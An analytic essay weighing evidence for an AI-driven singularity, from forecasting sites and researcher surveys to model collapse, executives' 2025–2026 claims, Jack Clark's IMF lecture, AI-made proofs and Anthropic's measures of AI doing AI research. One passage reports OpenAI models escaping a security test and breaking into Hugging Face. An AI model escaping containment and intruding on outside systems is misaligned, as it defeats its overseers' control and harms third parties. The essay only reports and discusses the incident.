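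Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. One of its questions, on "weakly general AI", is when a single system will be able to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on an American university entrance exam and play a video game, among other things. The forecast moved earlier, to 2033, in about a week. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), linked the change to the announcements of DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and a DeepMind paper about a model called Chinchilla. The paper suggested that developers had been using their compute inefficiently. Alexander was not sure that these were bigger advances than earlier ones. The forecast had also been 2033 in 2020, before drifting later. He wondered how much of the change was due to alarm, since many of the forecasters read LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky had just announced, in very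 bleak terms, that he expected AI to kill everyone.

In March 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in a little over two years, according to Chris_Leong's LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). One commenter pointed out that the site's forecasts were inconsistent, because forecasters expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI but full AGI about eight years after it, which would put superintelligence before full AGI. Another commenter fitted a line to the forecasts for full AGI, which had been getting earlier by 5.5 years for every year that passed, and found that the forecast date would meet the actual date on 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts made since the start of 2022 moved that date to 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without general agreement that AGI had arrived. Metaculus's question on weak AGI was also still open in July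 2026, with a listed date of August 2028.

Other groups' forecasts implied much later dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* combines forecasts from a tournament that closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, with a model of how much compute advanced AI would need. The estimated arrival date for advanced AI was 2060 based on forecasts by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 2046 based on forecasts by experts.

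The survey of AI researchers is the best evidence of a real change, because its questions stayed the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that the predicted date for machines doing every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in a single year. Other results show how little such dates should be trusted. The dates for doing every task and doing every occupation differ by 69 years, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance in a fixed year implied a date 34 years away. Even 34 years is less than the 37 of the previous survey, so some of the shift is probably real. For 32 narrower tasks, however, the average date moved by one year.

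The median researcher gave the same answers about the feedback loop in 2016, 2022 and 2023: a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines outperforming people at everything, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years.

### Signs from ability and signs from the loop

An AI system can be a sign of an approaching singularity either because it does something earlier systems could not or because it helps to build its successor. An intelligence explosion requires systems that help to build their successors, so a new ability matters to it only if that ability is useful for AI research.

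The abilities of image generators were a strong sign of a coming singularity, but the generators gave almost no sign of the loop in which AI helps build better AI. People at OpenAI made DALL-E 3, released in 2023, better than DALL-E 2, which could not advise them. The only real contribution of image generators to the loop was to attract investment, which pays for more chips and researchers. Streitfeld reports that Microsoft's market value rose by half a trillion dollars in the first part of 2023. However, any popular product can attract investment, and the research it funds is still done at human speed unless machines do some of it.

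Unlike image generators, chatbots that write code bear on the self-improvement loop. Altman's launch post for DALL-E 2 compared it with Copilot, a programming assistant that used an OpenAI model. He wrote that DALL-E 2 could produce a "complete work", while Copilot was still very far from writing a full program. In 2022, then, AI could only assist with programming, the field that matters most to the loop, although it could already produce finished images.

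GPT-4 narrowed the gap less than its test results suggested. Bubeck's team gave it a website's practice interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the site. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate can remember the previous day, and GPT-4 could not. Eisenstein cites a Purdue University study in which more than half of ChatGPT's answers to programmers' questions contained inaccuracies, so an engineer had to check everything.

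Even an unreliable assistant speeds up research a little. If, for example, programming takes 30 per cent of a research team's time and a chatbot halves that time, the team works about 18 per cent faster. This is real but weak evidence of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, because earlier programming tools had a similar effect. Since then, coding systems have become able to write complete programs, and AI laboratories now use them for much of their own code.

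Some people treated a measure of AI ability as enough on its own to date the singularity. Grossman described one used by Translated, an Italian translation company, which since 2011 had recorded how long professional editors took to correct each machine translation. The time had fallen in a nearly straight line. The company expected it to match the time for a perfect translation by the end of the decade, and believed the singularity would have arrived at that point. But a straight line shows no acceleration, and a system that translates perfectly may not be able to design anything. Such a trend could lead at most to Sandberg's linear takeover, and only in one skill.

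The novelist Charles Stross, whom Streitfeld also interviewed, thought the real promise of the technology was that companies could replace slow and expensive employees with software. If he is right, what image generators and chatbots can do could matter a great deal to illustrators and translators even without a singularity.

### Fluency and the appearance of a mind

Until recently, anyone who got a sensible answer to a question could safely assume a person had written it. Chatbots have made that assumption unsafe, but readers have been slow to adjust. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning statements into questions. Some users confided in it as if it were human. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

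Lemoine's reaction to LaMDA looks like a case of it. He told The Washington Post that if he had not known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. The transcript he published in 2022, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, opens with a note that he and a colleague had joined several conversations into one and edited some of their own questions, though never LaMDA's replies. A language model's reply depends on the text before it, so a reader of the edited version cannot tell exactly what each reply was continuing. In the first line, LaMDA introduces itself as a friendly and helpful language model, which suggests that much of its manner came from the way Google had set it up.

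Almost all other researchers rejected the claim, as Jeremy Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that a system trained on human dialogue would sound human. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Researchers disagreed about who was to blame. The linguist Emily Bender accused companies such as OpenAI of encouraging the mistake by promoting language models as a path to AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written in February that large models might be "slightly conscious".

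Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, drew the most useful lesson, that people easily confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines be good at designing machines, which is why Chalmers had measured intelligence by behaviour alone. If Lemoine had been right, the discovery would have raised urgent moral questions, but it would not have brought a singularity any closer, and his being wrong did not make one less likely.

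Doubts about whether language models have minds can also lead people to underestimate what the models can do. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an influential 2021 paper, described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without understanding them. That doesn't imply that the models can do little. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, told Eisenstein that when a model processes a story, researchers can sometimes find a rough map of the story's setting in the model's internal numbers. A model may need something like this map to predict the next word well enough. Researchers can test whether a model can fix a bug without first deciding whether it understands, which is partly a matter of definition.

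### Can generated data train the next model?

A generative model can also help its successor by producing training data for it. Both chatbots and image generators could do this. If generated data were as good as data from people, developers could make as much of it as their chips allowed.

The first experiments were discouraging. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the output of the one before. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the rare parts of the original data disappeared and the models drifted towards degenerate versions of what they had first learned, an effect called model collapse. A team led by Sina Alemohammad had found in 2023 that quality or variety declines in such a loop unless every generation receives enough fresh real data.

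Part of the cause is simple sampling. Suppose a word occurs k times in a very large collection of text. A model learns every word's frequency perfectly and then generates a new collection of the same size. The chance that the word does not appear in it at all is about e^(−k):

| Occurrences in the original, k | Chance of vanishing in one generation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

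If the next model is trained only on the new collection, a word missing from that collection can't come back. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at first. If the data instead follow a bell curve, the spread shrinks to nothing after about as many generations as there are samples in each, so with a million samples it takes about a million generations. Real models also have errors that don't come from sampling, so they may collapse sooner, but these results suggest that sampling alone is no great threat to a laboratory that trains a few large models a year.

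The more important objection is that the collapsing models had lost access to the original data, which no developer has a reason to throw away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that collapse tends to follow when each generation's output replaces the real data, and shows that it does not when the output is added to them. A simple statistical model explains why. With replacement, every generation adds one unit of error, so the error after ten generations is ten. With accumulation, the nth generation's output is only one nth of the data, and the error it adds is at most 1/n²:

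1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total never passes that limit, however many generations follow. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, reached a compatible result for language models: training only on generated data makes collapse unavoidable, but mixing in real data prevents it if the generated share is small enough. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several more studies in which keeping the original data keeps the error bounded.

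Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is solved. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck for recursive self-improvement that persists in larger models and can begin with very small amounts of generated data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the opposite view, that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker in realistic training. The two sides sometimes define collapse differently. Training on a mixture of human and generated data can keep errors from growing without limit and still produce a worse model than training on the same amount of new human data.

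Developers have meanwhile trained models on generated text. Microsoft reported that such text made up about 40 per cent of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small language model released in December 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its reasoning model R1 partly on about 600,000 worked solutions generated by an earlier version, after discarding those with wrong answers. It then used the same collection to train several smaller models, which improved greatly. Language models have kept improving through 2026, which would be surprising if generated data generally ruined them. But the leading laboratories publish little about their training data, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from generated data.

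DeepSeek's filtering step is the main difference from the collapse experiments. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five. In sixteen attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97 per cent. If a program can recognise a correct solution, the developer can train the next model on it, and that model may solve similar problems at the first attempt. A model still generates the data, but the check adds information the first model did not reliably have.

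This works best where checking is quick and certain, as with mathematical answers or code that can be tested. It is harder with pictures, because no program can determine for certain which of two unicorns is better, but there are partial substitutes. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reduces collapse in diffusion models by choosing generated images that keep the training set varied, and people do some filtering themselves when they publish one picture out of hundreds, as Cheng did. AI research falls in between, because a program can test in seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a new training method is good can take weeks and many chips.

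## 2025 and 2026: public claims that the singularity has begun

In 2023 the people who saw signs of a singularity in chatbots were mostly outside observers, and most of them hedged. Over the next three years the heads of the leading AI companies began to make the claim, first as a joke and then as a plain statement.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

On 4 January 2025 Sam Altman posted a six-word story on X that read "near the singularity; unclear which side". He soon explained that it was about either the idea that we live in a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. He offered no evidence, and on the second reading there could hardly be any, because someone just past the critical moment would notice nothing special about it.

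His essay "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, was more definite. It opens by claiming that we are "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. As evidence, Altman wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, and that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. He also described a feedback loop in which AI tools were helping researchers build better AI ("a larval version of recursive self-improvement") and revenue from AI was paying for more data centres. He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026.

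Altman meant a gradual change that people get used to while it happens. He wrote that progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is "one smooth curve". This fits badly with the metaphor of an event horizon, since an exponential curve has no point of no return. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, called the essay self-contradictory and complained that it never defines the term.

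In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that we had entered the singularity. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, who had said that he did more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. One programmer's productivity over a holiday is weak evidence for Musk's claim. Marcus also notes that Musk had said much the same in 2025 and as far back as 2017, so we can learn little from his 2026 post about what changed that year. In August Axios quoted him giving a reason, that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and the number of such tasks has grown enormously since then, but Musk did not say how many would be enough, or which ones.

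In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of standing in the "foothills of the singularity", which implies that most of the climb is still ahead. Even Marcus thought this was the safer claim. In August Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios took these moves as the clearest institutional evidence that AI's builders see something extraordinary coming. Changing jobs is a bigger commitment than posting on X, so the moves are better evidence of sincerity, but researchers have been making sincere and mistaken predictions about dates since the 1960s.

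In July, Altman stopped hedging and said on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) dates the episode to 25 July. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, written for Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that Altman recalled discussing superintelligence with colleagues at lunch ten years earlier, when none of them expected to see it. In the remarks that the press quoted, Altman neither defined the singularity nor gave evidence that it had begun. Both sides soon argued over an event from the same month, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some people saw it as a sign that machines were slipping out of control, while others saw it as a failure of OpenAI's precautions.

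Altman, Musk and Hassabis all lead organisations whose value depends partly on the belief that AI will soon do far more than it does now. This is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. Not all their peers use the word "singularity". Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", which is a weaker claim.

### Missing definitions and frozen models

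Since none of the executives had defined the singularity, Marcus tried the usual definitions one at a time. Against the definition of technology beyond human control, he said that people can still switch the systems off. He said that Kurzweil's merger of people with machines had plainly not happened, and he did not think we had reached a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. The last definition was I. J. Good's machine that far surpasses any human at everything. Marcus tested it with a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current AI could do at most two of them. He also cited companies that had announced cuts because of AI and then quietly rehired people.

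Most of these answers are sound. The off switch is the weakest, because it gives less control than it seems to if nobody is willing to use it. Marcus himself says that greed keeps companies from using it, and Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would make superhuman machines impossible to stop even if everyone could see the danger. Good's machine is a fair test of the claim that the singularity has arrived, but a less fair test of the claim that it has begun, because the machine comes some way into the process. The rehiring concerns how well AI does ordinary office work, and a system could perform poorly in a call centre but still speed up research at the laboratory that built it.

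Marcus doubted that anyone knows what "singularity" means. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, in a reply to Altman, thought it had a precise meaning. Their definition, taken from Vinge, requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They argued that today's systems do neither.

Riemer and Peter argue that language models do not improve themselves because a model's internal numbers are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from the tasks it completes. To make a better model, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. This correctly describes most deployed models, but it rules out less than they suggest. Good's machine had to design a better machine, which does not require altering itself while running. A model whose numbers are fixed can help with that design by writing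 code or generating training data. Riemer and Peter accept that models do such work but reply, also correctly, that people start and direct the process. The disagreement is then about how much of the work of building each new model is done by machines, which nobody can settle by checking whether a model's numbers change between training runs.

On the other half of the definition, they deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract and fails at things any child can do, so in their view neither can be called more intelligent. This is close to Chollet's 2017 objection, and Chalmers's version of the argument partly avoids both in the same way. Riemer and Peter are more persuasive about why people believe otherwise. Because the systems talk as we do, people assume that there is a mind behind the words and that it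 is catching up with ours, an effect Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction". It is the ELIZA effect applied to forecasts. It helps explain why people interpret a security failure as an awakening, but it can't explain away measurable improvements, such as in how often a program works.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Fortune that losing control of an AI was only part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Both are reasonable concerns, but an intelligence explosion requires neither, because machines could rapidly design better machines while doing exactly what their owners asked.

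### Clark's lecture at the IMF

Jack Clark was the first of the executives to present an argument to an audience likely to test it. He began as a journalist covering data centres, joined OpenAI in 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the text two days later in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

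Clark defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much "that it is hard for humans to keep up", and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun. He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's singularity required minds greater than ours. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, a Polish news report, explains the singularity as the moment when AI starts to escape human control, and also reports Clark's view that people are still in control. That view would contradict his claim that the singularity has begun under TVN24's definition, but not under his own.

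Put in order, his argument runs:

1. For half a century the number of researchers has grown quickly while each has produced less, because ideas are getting harder to find.
2. AI can now do part of the work of highly trained people, most obviously in software.
3. The same general systems are starting to contribute to mathematics, biology and laboratory work.
4. A human expert takes decades to train, but a computer can run many copies of an AI system at once.
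5. Discoveries lead to better technology and infrastructure, which allow people to build more capable AI.
6. Science as a whole will therefore speed up in the coming years.

Clark's argument starts from a fact that Thorstad had used against a singularity, but Clark used it to argue the other way. If a shortage of researchers limits progress, a technology that supplies them should matter a great deal.

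For the second step, he said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and the figure comes from the company that sells the tool. For the third, he mentioned viruses that researchers had designed from scratch using AI, laboratory equipment that AI operates remotely, and largely AI-designed drugs in clinical trials. Trials still limit the speed of drug development because they have to follow patients for months or years, however quickly a computer proposed the molecule. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), an excited Chinese account of the lecture, claims that drug development will shrink from ten years to a few weeks, but the trials alone take longer than that.

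Clark had opened the lecture by saying that, as a human being, there was only one of him and that preparing him had taken almost forty years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he later asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of him at the same time. He thought every human scientist would supervise hundreds or thousands of expert machines. 新智元 puts the number of full-time researchers in the world today at ten million, who would direct a billion digital ones.

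That is a hundred copies for each scientist. A scientist who spent a 40-hour week only on supervision could give each copy 24 minutes, or less than two and a half minutes with a thousand copies. Either the copies need very little supervision, in which case the human is no longer doing much of the research, or most of their results wait for someone to check them. Whether many copies would make science much faster therefore depends on how well machines can check one another, which Clark's picture of the supervising scientist does not settle.

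The fifth step is the feedback loop, which Asianet Newsable describes as broad. Better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make still better AI possible. This loop depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres, the kind of production that Forethought found slowest to respond but most likely to keep accelerating. If Clark is right about this loop, the speed-up he expects should start slowly and last a long time. But he told his audience that governments had "a small number of years" to act, which better fits a faster loop where AI improves its own software. He did say that AI is contributing to its own development, but most of his examples came from other sciences.

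Clark has more to gain than most people who have made this claim. TVN24 notes that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in November at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars. Clark acknowledged part of the problem in the newsletter, where he calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. He also asked for international rules and strict human oversight of AI in biology, which a company that only wanted to impress investors might have left out, although strict rules can also benefit a market leader.

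### The $44 trillion economy

The newspapers reported one number from the lecture. Clark said that in an economic model made at Anthropic, American output reaches $44 trillion in 2030, compared with a little under $31 trillion now. He agreed that this sounded far-fetched, but said it would follow if the technology kept improving.

The model comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It treats the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI takes over some tasks, helps people with others and doesn't affect the rest. The user enters guesses about how capable AI will be and how widely firms will use it, and the model calculates growth, wages and unemployment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, gives results for three sets of guesses. The first row shows the path without AI.

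| Scenario | US output in 2030, at 2025 prices | Gain over the path without AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.5 trillion | – | about 60% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% |

Clark's figure is in the last row. The paper assigns it no probability and says that none of the scenarios is a prediction. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. In the company's survey of almost 11,000 American adults, about a tenth gave answers that lead to a similar scenario.

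Press reports were imprecise about the details. Asianet Newsable's headline gave a surge of "nearly 50 per cent", but the figure is 44 per cent and includes growth that would occur in the model without any AI. Several outlets quoted annual growth of 15 per cent, which is the rate reached by 2030; the average from 2026 is about 9 per cent. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes AI performing almost all knowledge-based tasks, but the paper's figure is almost half of today's cognitive work.

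The table also shows that workers would get 45.2 per cent of $44.4 trillion, or about $20.1 trillion. They would get the same amount without AI, as 60 per cent of $33.5 trillion. The owners of capital would receive the whole gain of nearly $11 trillion, and almost one in five people in cognitive jobs would be out of work.

In the model, nearly all of the 32 per cent comes from machines doing existing office work more cheaply, whereas Clark said that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions. He also told his audience to expect faster science, but faster discovery adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity in every scenario, because research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments, and because a few years is too short for new ideas to build up.

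Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce a singularity. It leaves out some of the ways research and automation feed each other. They knew this, since Korinek helped write the 2026 paper whose simulation reached a singularity within six years, and Charles Jones had worked on an earlier model with the same property. They regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it too low. Clark may therefore be right that science will contribute much more than this, but the $44 trillion is not evidence for it. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but this is a guess about how the systems would become so capable and an assumption of the scenario, not a result.

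IMF staff were more cautious in a note published around the time of the meetings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), they said that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains.

### Mathematical proofs as signs

The strongest evidence in Clark's lecture was scientific. 新智元 reports that he showed the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very hard questions from many subjects, rising from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems written by professional mathematicians, rising from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent.

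A newer test uses 50 theoretical physics problems that physicists drew from their own unpublished research. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved 49, according to the preprint that EconoTimes cites. According to 新智元, the best systems initially scored in the eighties, but the graders then rechecked answers they had marked wrong and found that in several cases the physicists had made the mistake. This is impressive, but the marking was uneven if the graders rechecked only answers that differed from the physicists'. The score could then rise but not fall, since an answer that repeated a physicist's error would still be marked correct.

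Results on open mathematical problems are harder to dismiss than exam results, because nobody has an answer that could leak. In August OpenAI said that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Clark said that people had used AI to "propose solutions" to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that in many cases the core insight came from the AI.

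The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians don't know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. The question is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. The institute pays only after a solution has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so a solution announced in the autumn of 2026 could not win before the autumn of 2028.

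How long checking takes depends on the kind of result. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a simple test, another set of polynomials can undo it. Someone could disprove it with one set of formulas that passes the test but sends two different inputs to the same output, and a computer could confirm this almost at once. A proof of the conjecture would have to cover every possible set, so somebody would have to check each step.

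Programs can now do much of that. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, software checks that every line follows from the ones before. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but people still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the problem they wanted solved. OpenAI, which had claimed the Navier–Stokes result in September, released 722 manuscripts by the same model in October, many with Lean proofs. It warned that the others could contain errors.

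The proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed in November 2026 has to pass the same checks. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. That function controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Well-known mathematicians have announced proofs before, including Michael Atiyah in 2018, and none has held up, so a claim alone is weak evidence, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

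Suppose, though, that all these results are correct. They would finish off the view that language models can only rearrange what people have written.

They would still not show that AI is improving AI. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed his ability and gave other mathematicians new methods, but it did not make them more intelligent. Similarly, knowing whether a fluid can reach infinite speed doesn't help anyone train a better model. Skill at mathematics may not carry over to AI research either, because a program can reject a bad proof quickly, while a new training method is slow and expensive to test.

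The one direct way machine-made proofs could improve AI is as training data. Checked proofs are reliable worked examples, so developers can train the next model on them, as DeepSeek did with filtered solutions in 2025. A laboratory could test whether this loop works by training two otherwise identical models, one with the proofs and one without, and comparing how well they do AI research.

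## 2025 and 2026: how much of AI research AI now does

Training a model on machine-made proofs would be one small way for AI to help build AI. By 2026 laboratories were reporting many larger ones, and they differ in how much they imply. AI might:

- write code for a laboratory
- carry out research tasks, such as running experiments
- make AI progress as a whole measurably faster
- make it faster by an amount that grows with each new model.

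A laboratory can have any of these without the ones below it, but an intelligence explosion requires the last one. The evidence is weaker for items further down the list, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which is measuring its own product.

### Writing code

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs itself. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

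The 80 per cent figure is probably about right, since it comes from counting lines of code rather than from people's impressions. If anything, it is a little low, because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

There is less evidence on quality. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have missed the same mistakes as the copy that did the work.

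Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had been putting off such repairs and would not have spent four years on them, so the fixes should not be counted as four years saved.

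OpenAI similarly said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

### Why 80 per cent of the code is not five times the research

If people write only a fifth of the code, it is tempting to conclude that they can do research five times as fast. An invented researcher with a 40-hour week shows what is wrong with this:

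| Activity | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 12 | 2.4 |
| Reviewing and correcting code | 4 | 7 |
| Waiting for experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 10 | 10 |
| Meetings and writing up | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 33.4 |

AI writes 80 per cent of the code, which cuts the time spent writing code by 80 per cent. Reviewing takes longer because the researcher has to understand code they didn't write. The same research now takes 33.4 hours instead of 40, so it goes about 1.2 times as fast. Even if all 16 hours of work on code disappeared, the other 24 hours would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times. For research to go five times as fast, those 24 hours would also have to shrink to eight.

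The example may overstate how much AI speeds up research, because AI probably writes the easy lines first, and those always took less time than the hard ones. It may also understate the speedup, because researchers can try experiments that were too tedious when they had to write the code themselves, and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can work overnight.

Amdahl's law already applies at Anthropic, which says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a test on past failures of the company's chatbot site, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

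### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it a program that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would speed up 52-fold. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is fixed and success is measured by running time.

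In another project, closer to ordinary research, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0 per cent if it did no better than the weak supervisor alone and 100 per cent if it did as well as training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

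Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long. The agents were still cheap, at about $22 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, with access to the session's outcome, compared the answer with what the researcher did. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

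Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent among the best evidence for acceleration, but they don't mention that Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If every moment resembled one group or the other, a researcher would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time for the model's suggestions to be better more than half the time. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64 per cent.

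Outside studies report more mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in the AI's research judgement and execution across four attempts at autonomous research, a very small sample. But in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues found that researchers rated AI-generated ideas highly compared with human ones. Judging which ideas are worth pursuing may be harder for AI than generating them.

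The laboratories' reports on their models are consistent with this. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that its judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose the goal. Much of the difficulty of research is in arriving at a well-specified experiment.

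### Anthropic's automation index

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic introduced in September 2026, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

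In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic worked this out from internal records, such as messages between staff, and used its own models to rate them. A model could easily mistake a confident progress report for finished work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI and the lack of a standard method.

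A percentage can also rise because the total number of tasks has changed. Suppose people lead all 100 tasks at a laboratory, which then has Claude lead 35 small extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, although people are doing as much as before. Some of Anthropic's increase may have come from such extra work, given its long-postponed repairs.

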